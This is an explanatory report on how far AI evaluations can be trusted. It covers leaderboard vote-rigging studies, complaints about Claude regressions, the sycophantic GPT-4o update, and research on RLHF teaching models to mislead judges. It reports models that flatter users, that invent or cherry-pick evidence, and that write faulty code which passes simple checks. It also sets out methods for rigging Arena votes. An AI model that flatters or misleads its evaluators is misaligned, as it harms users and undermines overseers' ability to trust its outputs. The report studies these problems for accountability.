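People still find basketball results meaningful, even though 17 games out of 110,000 decide which team comes first. Very little evidence separates two competitors when they are almost level, and the two leaders here were both versions of GPT-4. MT-bench was more robust, perhaps because experts judged carefully designed questions, though it also compared only six models.

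A lead that exceeds the error margins is much harder to overturn. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) required the challenger to finish ahead with no overlap between the two margins, which took about 13 times as many changes on average. Changing votes at random hardly affected the overall order. Readers who treat models with overlapping margins as tied therefore avoid most of this fragility, although Huang and colleagues found cases where a few deletions also changed rankings based on the margins.

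On the same 57,477 votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change the leader by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. Huang and colleagues had done it with two deletions, so these counts depend on the search method, and a better search might find smaller ones. Ordinary visitors can add votes but can't reverse or delete them. On three of the seven datasets, including Vision Arena and WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini's team could not change the leader by adding votes, even when they added 5% of the total.

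### Experiments in rigging

The models in a battle are unnamed, so someone who wants to promote one first has to recognise it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that this is often possible, because models have distinctive writing styles. Their classifier picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time. They had warned Arena of the risk in September 2024, and ran their attacks on an offline copy of the ranking, built from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models.

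Voting for a target model whenever it appears is a slow way to raise its ranking, because Arena had more than 190 models and any one of them would appear in only about 1% of battles. Min and colleagues found a faster way. Arena calculates all ratings together, so a vote between two other models also moves the target's position slightly, and an attacker can use almost every battle.

In the main experiment, the attacker cast 20,000 votes and always knew which models were answering. Voting only in the target model's own battles raised it by about four places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten. The attack still worked when the attacker could identify the models in only half of the battles, and when up to 100,000 honest votes arrived at the same time. A more realistic trial with 25 models and an imperfect classifier produced average gains of three to five places. Adjusting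 the scores for answer length, as Arena does, didn't stop the attack.

According to the study's abstract, "hundreds" of rigged votes can improve a model's ranking. That many can move a model up a place when its neighbours are close, but the main results required thousands. The targets were mostly middling or weak models that started around 92nd, so the results don't show what it would take to reach first place.

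Other estimates appear to conflict with these. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google, Berkeley and elsewhere who worked with Arena's developers, estimates that altering the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes. Min and colleagues, citing the same paper, say that moving a model one place takes more than 10,000 battles low in the table and more than 20,000 near the top. The figures differ because the smaller one counts only votes in battles where the attacker believes the target model is present, while the larger ones count every battle needed to find it.

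By a rough calculation, one extra win in evenly matched battles raises a model with *n* votes by about 347/*n* points. A model with 3,000 votes therefore needs about 43 extra wins to gain 5 points. If it appears in one of every hundred battles, someone rigging the vote would have to go through about 4,000 battles to supply those wins. With 30,000 votes, both numbers are ten times as high. A score is easiest to move soon after a model arrives, when it has few votes and Arena is showing it more often than usual, which is also when developers and journalists quote it.

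Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote and a system for detecting malicious users. The collaboration with its developers led Arena to begin adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. These make it harder to vote thousands of times, but they can't detect a real person who votes dishonestly.

Min and colleagues tested defences that examine the votes. Suspending users who repeatedly give the same response removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical comparison with normal voting behaviour caught some cleverer attacks, but it became much less reliable when the attacker mixed in ordinary-looking votes. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted a confident prediction. Under the strictest version, the attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten otherwise. This filter also discards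 honest votes against a strong favourite, so using it on Arena would make the favourites' leads look larger than they are.

Developers are best placed to rig votes, since they know how their own models write. Singh and colleagues pointed out that Arena also tells developers when a test begins and which alias their model has. People who bet on the ranking also have a motive. None of these studies found anyone rigging the live site, but they weren't designed to. They used past votes, and Arena removes suspicious voting patterns before it releases its data.

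The experiments from 2026 don't test the current defences either. *InterPol* (2026) simulates an attack using about 140,000 battles that Arena released in July 2025, and says it does not estimate the cost of manipulating a live platform. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used stored data, and found ways to promote a chosen model with fewer votes than Min's method needed. Few people outside Arena are in a position to know how hard it would be to rig the platform today.

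### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three per developer. They also asked it to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, choose pairings to reduce uncertainty, and list every retired model.

Arena did the last of these and now keeps a public list. It also began to label scores based on pre-release votes. At first, LMArena called a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label now applies to every model that was tested anonymously, but the rule no longer includes a threshold for fresh votes.

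Arena did not adopt the demands that would have restricted developers most. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private variants, limited only by the system's capacity. Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw a variant before the test ends. But once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

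Arena's policy has become slightly less informative about sampling. In April 2026 Arena gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of a departure from equal exposure. In the later version, it mentions only adjustments for the integrity of the ranking and the experience of users. Both versions guarantee that at least 20% of battles are between public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model.

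A simple remedy for lucky scores is to restart the vote count at release. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four of its rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. It didn't give the reason in its changelog. Doing this for every model would remove the selection error immediately, but margins of error would be wider in the first weeks.

Readers would still not know how many variants a developer had tried, so they couldn't tell whether a new model near the top of the table was the only version tested or the best of 27.

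### Who pays Arena

The companies that Arena ranks are also its customers. Arena says in its *FAQ* that it funds itself by selling evaluations to businesses, model labs and developers, to help them "shape and improve their future products". It became a company in April 2025, the month *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out, and started selling evaluations that September. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026), its annualised revenue reached $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the $100 million is a projection of recent sales over a full year, not a total of signed subscriptions.

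Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion and another $200 million in October at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round, and Andreessen Horowitz, Felicis, Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital also invested.

Arena's policy includes no way to buy a place in the ranking and does not require payment to list a model. Selling places outright would also hurt Arena's business, because its customers pay for the opinions of voters whom people trust.

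Money could still affect the ranking without anyone breaking these rules. The paid service gives a lab details of what Arena's users like and dislike, and a lab that acts on them should do better in the public ranking, where the same users vote. Arena would call such changes improvements to the model, as it did in its reply to Singh and colleagues. Arena sells to the labs it ranks, and its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply human feedback for training.

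Labs and businesses also have few alternatives to Arena. Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by public vote, closed in March 2026, according to The Next Web. A lab that dislikes its Arena score can't easily cite a similar ranking, and Arena faces less of a threat from a competitor with stricter rules.

Arena has published a fraction of the votes and the code that calculates the ranking, so outsiders can look for errors in the method. Checking for favouritism is harder, because Arena leaves private battles out of the datasets it releases.

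## User complaints that Claude had got worse, 2025 and 2026

A paying user may use a model all day for months, unlike a visitor to Arena, and will often notice, or think they notice, when it changes. In the late summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Both times Anthropic found real faults that its own tests had missed. The complaints disputed the capability claim that a model still works as well as it did at launch, which developers rarely state explicitly.

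### Three server faults in 2025

Users first reported problems in early August 2025. Anthropic couldn't tell these reports apart from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It found three faults in the systems that run the models and explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. A user whose first message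 went to a wrong server was likely to have follow-ups sent there too, so some people were affected much more than the averages suggest. The error was much rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The affected models occasionally assigned a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English could include Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

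The third bug was harder to find. Claude writes by choosing each token at random from the most probable candidates. A large model runs on many chips, so finding those candidates means comparing numbers held on different chips. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to do this. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

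After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and undid the change on Opus 3 after noticing user reports consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too.

Anthropic usually checks Claude with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks didn't detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect this way, since one that ruins 0.8% of responses lowers a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the noise in most tests.

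Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so an engineer might read on a forum that Claude had produced nonsense but be unable to see the exchange. The complaints contradicted each other because three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not connect them with the traffic change it had made that day.

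Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the servers customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. In early March 2026 Anthropic began looking into a new wave of complaints about it. On 23 April the company published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which this time traced the problems to three changes in the product.

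On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

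The change of 26 March was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after a break. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing that reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The bug probably also used up customers' usage allowances faster, since each request had to reprocess text that would otherwise have come from a cache.

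The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. The company took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. When Anthropic later had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code along with the related code, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

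Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends with every request. With this line, Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a drop of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

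Anthropic did not give an error margin for the 3% drop or say how many evaluations it had run. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though both results came from the same evaluation.

The changes did not affect developers whose own programs send requests to Claude through the API. Those developers write their own system prompt, set the effort level and decide whether to clear old reasoning. Claude Code does this for its users, and Anthropic had changed what Claude Code sent. Two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, had the same problems.

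Many of Anthropic's staff had been using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The company said it would move more of them to the public build, test every change to the system prompt on each model, and release risky changes gradually. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

### What users suspected

Many users thought Anthropic was weakening Claude on purpose to save computing power. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's reply that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". The suspicion returned in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that people felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic did not deny that computing power was short; according to InfoQ (2026), it told Fortune that the whole industry faced this constraint.

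Anthropic's findings support only part of the accusation. The three faults of 2025 and the bug in clearing old reasoning were mistakes. The limit on words was deliberate, but Anthropic had not expected it to make the code worse. Anthropic chose to lower the effort after seeing test results, trading some quality for speed. So users who believed Anthropic had turned down Claude's thinking were right about that month.

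Users who called the change secret were wrong, because Claude Code had announced it in a dialog box. But such a notice is easy to miss. One programmer on the forum Hacker News learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and lost about a day of work. Claude Code was running the same model at a lower effort setting, so Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is still accurate in a narrow sense, though this may not reassure paying customers.

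Almost everything known about the causes comes from Anthropic. Outsiders can inspect some of what Claude Code does on their own computers, but not how requests are routed between servers. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still saw the instructions on brevity in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Others complained that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, which Anthropic's account doesn't mention. Anthropic's two accounts are more believable because they are detailed and much of the detail is embarrassing, but there may be causes beyond the six it found.

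OpenAI missed a fault in a similar inquiry into complaints about its programming tool Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team had found several small problems and no conclusive large one. An outside developer later traced another fault to a security measure that ran every time Codex started. According to johnzfitch's timeline in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the fault first reached users on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported it with a reproduction and benchmarks on 8 January 2026, and dates the fix to the next day. It is unclear how many of the original complaints this fault explains.

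### Complaints against a background rate

People complain after most releases, whether or not anything is broken. On 2 September 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected posts from users who called the model a step backwards, along with complaints about a new Google model. The blog exists to document the failings of AI, so its selection favours complaints, although it noted that some people defended the models. In July, Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that the latest models misread his intentions and treated him as if he were asking about nefarious topics.

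Such complaints can be sincere and still say little about a fault. What matters is how much more common they are when there is a fault than when there isn't:

odds of a fault after complaints = odds before × (chance of complaints with a fault ÷ chance of complaints without one)

In an invented example, a company has a serious fault in 10 weeks out of 100. Complaints surge in 8 of those 10 weeks, but also in 36 of the 90 weeks without a fault, because of new releases, price changes or a popular thread. Of the 44 weeks with a surge, 8 have a fault, so a surge raises the probability of a fault from 10% to only 18%. If complaints surged in just 5% of the weeks without a fault, a surge would raise the probability to 64%.

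Now suppose that people report Thai characters in English answers in 2 of the 10 weeks with a fault, but in only one ordinary week in a thousand. A week with such reports then has a 96% chance of containing a fault, even if only a handful of people have written in. A specific symptom that hardly ever occurs without a fault is much stronger evidence of one than many posts saying that Claude feels dumber.

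The same reasoning helps explain why Anthropic was slow in August 2025. Suppose a misrouted request is ten times as likely as a normal one to lead to a complaint (again, an invented figure). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, total complaints rise by about 7%, too little to notice among ordinary ups and downs. If 16% are misrouted, complaints rise to about 2.4 times the normal level.

Counting posts is also unreliable because complaints are not independent. Someone who has read that Claude is getting worse will blame Claude for poor results they would otherwise have attributed to luck or a vague prompt. Users may also be trying harder tasks than before, on a code base that has grown, and people can misjudge how much a tool is speeding up their work. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, the maker of another AI product wrote that heavy users always say the model is declining,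 even when every statistic shows otherwise. Several times, this person had announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users wrote in to praise the model's recovery.

Dismissing all complaints would also have been a mistake. Anthropic thanked the users who had sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said these users had made it possible to find and fix the 2026 problems.

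### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Users had made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-4 in the spring and summer of 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tried to find out whether they were right by giving the March and June versions of the model the same questions. In their most quoted result, from the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

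Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in that test was prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". They argued that GPT-4 had switched from one answer to the other and had never been good at the task. They also objected that the study had counted the June version's code as a failure because the formatting marks around it kept it from running unedited.

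Chen, Zaharia and Zou later tested GPT-4 on a mix of prime and composite numbers, and its accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on an even mix, which fits the view that the June version was mostly repeating one answer. But the March version did better than that, so part of the decline was real.

Any such comparison has to account for a model answering the same question differently on two attempts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they compared one version with itself. A difference between versions has to exceed this variation to be meaningful.

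A change in a model's behaviour can still cause problems for users. Software that relied on GPT-4 returning bare code stopped working in June, whether or not the model had become less capable.

### One team's session logs

The most detailed complaint of 2026 relied on session records rather than memory. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed it in early April on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. According to LeadDev, she wrote that no one could trust Claude with complex engineering any longer. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which are individual actions by Claude such as opening or changing a file.

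| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These changes are large, and they match programmers' descriptions of a tool that edited code before reading the surrounding code. They are also much harder to attribute to users' moods than a forum post is.

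But the periods differ in other ways. In February the user ran one to three Claude sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and by early March that had risen to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. The counts of unread edits imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one. Most of the January logs were missing because Claude had deleted them. A script that stops Claude from quitting early intervened 173 times, and never before 8 March. The counts before and after that date may not be comparable, because the script's phrases came from incidents in the bad period and it could not have intervened before it existed.

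Vanik attributed the decline to a reduction in thinking. From early March, Claude Code no longer saved the text of the model's reasoning, so Vanik estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block. For blocks that had both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. The typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. Vanik suspected that Anthropic was limiting the model's reasoning and had hidden the text so that nobody would notice.

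Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He attributed the shorter thinking to a feature that arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to think, and to the lower effort setting that followed in early March. The February change fits the logs well, since reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the week after. Anthropic's April list, which begins on 4 March, does not include that change.

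The logs show a real change in how Claude worked for this team, starting about three weeks before the first cause that Anthropic later acknowledged, but they don't establish the cause. The report's author replied that the problem persisted with effort at its maximum and the new feature off, and Anthropic's later account does not address this. The evidence for rationing by load is weak. If Anthropic had cut thinking at busy times, thinking should have been longer outside working hours, but after 8 March it was about 18% shorter. Claude wrote the analysis at the request of a user who was already convinced that it had got worse, and ended it with a plea for its ability to think to be restored.

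Few others could repeat the exercise, because Claude Code deletes session logs after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting.

### Daily trackers

Results logged during ordinary work can change because the model changed or because the work did. MarginLab, which says it has no ties to the developers of leading models, avoids this problem by giving Claude Code similar tasks every day. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* traces MarginLab's tracker to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. The tracker runs 50 programming tasks a day through the same Claude Code that customers use, so it can catch faults in the product as well as in the model.

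A daily run of 50 tasks can detect only large changes. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate has to move by about 13.8 points to reach the tracker's threshold for statistical significance. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for about four weeks' 1,400 tasks. Around the end of January 2026, the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month. In a discussion reproduced by frontpage, a co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, said much of the movement could come from the small sample. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

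Anthropic's instruction on brevity was in force for four days, at 50 tracker tasks a day. With only 200 tasks, the threshold for detecting a drop is about 7 points, so the tracker would have missed a drop of 3. A tracker needs about 4,400 tasks before a change and 4,400 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop from a pass rate near one half. At 50 tasks a day, those two periods would take about three months each. Repeating the same tasks reduces the noise somewhat, but a tracker this small is still suited to detecting large or lasting declines.

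Anthropic could also recognise the tracker's tasks and give them better service. Nobody has shown that it does, and the 4% drop suggests that any such effort was limited.

### Testing which model a provider serves

Some users suspected something simpler, that a provider was advertising one model and running another. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this that needs only the model's answers. In their main experiments it works as follows:

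1. Choose 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the provider.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Average this count over pairs of trusted answers (A), pairs of provider answers (B) and mixed pairs (C).
4. Calculate A + B − 2C. If both sources run the same model, mixed pairs should be as similar as the others and the result should be close to zero.
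5. Repeat the calculation many times with both sets of answers drawn from the trusted copy, to see how large a result chance alone produces.

In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting a model that had been compressed to save money or altered to watermark its text. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another, the test detected every swap except those between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

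They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released models. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its small Llama 3 differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

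A difference does not necessarily mean a decline, since on programming tasks the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of "shadow APIs" (unofficial services that resell access to well-known models), cautions that passing the test does not rule out a difference either, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. The study found that one service's GPT-5 differed statistically from OpenAI's on both question sets reported for that comparison.

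Newer methods make constant monitoring cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some providers return with each token. A one-token prompt and a one-token answer are enough to detect a single step of further training. Many providers don't return these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two tokens. A slight change in the model will change which token is more likely. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only the output.

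Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against and can only compare today's answers with ones saved earlier. In early August 2025, a sample of 250 answers from Sonnet 4 would have included about two from the wrong servers, far too few to notice. In March 2026, a test through the API would have correctly found no change, while people using Claude Code were getting worse results.

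A saved sample is most useful when a provider updates a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A safety result from the first test would have been out of date by the second, and customers could not have known this from the name.

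## The GPT-4o update and a trial of coding assistants

Many of the users who complained about Claude were right that something had changed. In two other cases, both from the first half of 2025, users' impressions were misleading. People who tried an update to ChatGPT liked it, which helped persuade OpenAI to release it. Within days, the company withdrew the update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In the other case, a group of experienced programmers thought AI tools had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, but the tasks had taken about 19% longer with the tools.

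### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces the updated model's sycophancy partly to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers and reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

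For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Adding such a signal can change which answers training rewards. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if both signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70.

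OpenAI believes something like this happened. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that isolated each change's effect.

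Before launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users. The company also ran A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured it.

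Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose to launch the update, which had good test results, despite a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it's hard to know how much weight their unease deserved. Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that odd behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down, and that relying on such judgements "feels risky".

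### Launch and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

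Users had meanwhile been posting examples. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained on OpenAI's forum that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and quoted the line "You are divine and chosen". Willison heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In the first, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become supportive but disingenuous. In the second, it said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

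OpenAI didn't publish how often the model behaved this way. But the company, which had access to usage data and user feedback, confirmed the complaint, so the evidence goes beyond a few striking posts.

### Why approval and outrage can both be real

An A/B test measures an average, which a rare failure hardly affects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 75% of the answers they rate from a new model, compared with 72% for the old one, but that the new model encourages someone to do something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000. A test with 10,000 rated conversations per model would easily detect the three-point gain but would include only about one such conversation. Even if that user clicked thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

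OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation, a failure in one of every 10,000 conversations would occur 50,000 times a week, and a few dozen screenshots would be enough to make it a news story. The screenshots would accurately show a kind of failure that an accurate average conceals, but not how often it occurs.

Someone whose bad plan ChatGPT has just praised is also unlikely to click thumbs-down, though a stranger who reads the exchange may see at once that the plan is bad. A compliment may be pleasant the first time, but a user who gets the same praise for a tenth mediocre idea in a row may realise that it means nothing. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

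OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with praise that users grow tired of, but it is less likely to help users who never find out that the model gave them bad advice.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Voters on Arena reward length and formatting, so people may well reward agreement too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 widely used models side with the user. One source was a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, from which they chose 2,000 posts where the community had blamed the person asking. On average, the models cleared that person in 51%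 of cases, though Reddit's verdicts aren't definitive.

They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants read about a dispute in which most people had judged the user to be wrong, and imagined being that user. Each participant saw a randomly assigned AI answer that either endorsed the user's actions or agreed with the majority. In the second, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or not.

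| Effect of flattering answers | Imagined dispute | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Because participants were randomly assigned to a model, the flattery very probably caused these differences.

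The harm is clearer in the first experiment than in the second, because nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and a person who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise. The study also measured participants' intentions right after the conversation, and some may have called their friend the next day anyway.

The preference for flattery was modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale. But training can turn a modest preference into a strong tendency, because it repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever scores higher.

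Ordinary use provides similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant could disempower users in ways they would later regret. Such conversations were a small share of the total, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide, because only some users click the buttons and the flagged conversations may differ in other ways. The researchers also acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to an assistant.

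They also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training in place of a person. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer the higher score. Replacing raw thumbs-up data with a more careful scorer may therefore not fully solve the problem.

### When raters cannot check the answer

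Before the GPT-4o episode, some researchers had worried that training on human approval could make models more convincing without making them more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model to predict people's ratings, then training the main model to get high scores from it.

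One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues paid 35 people to judge the story answers, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. After the feedback training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, the judges accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

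Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code and described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the story, so its scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones and could reflect little except how persuasive an argument sounded.

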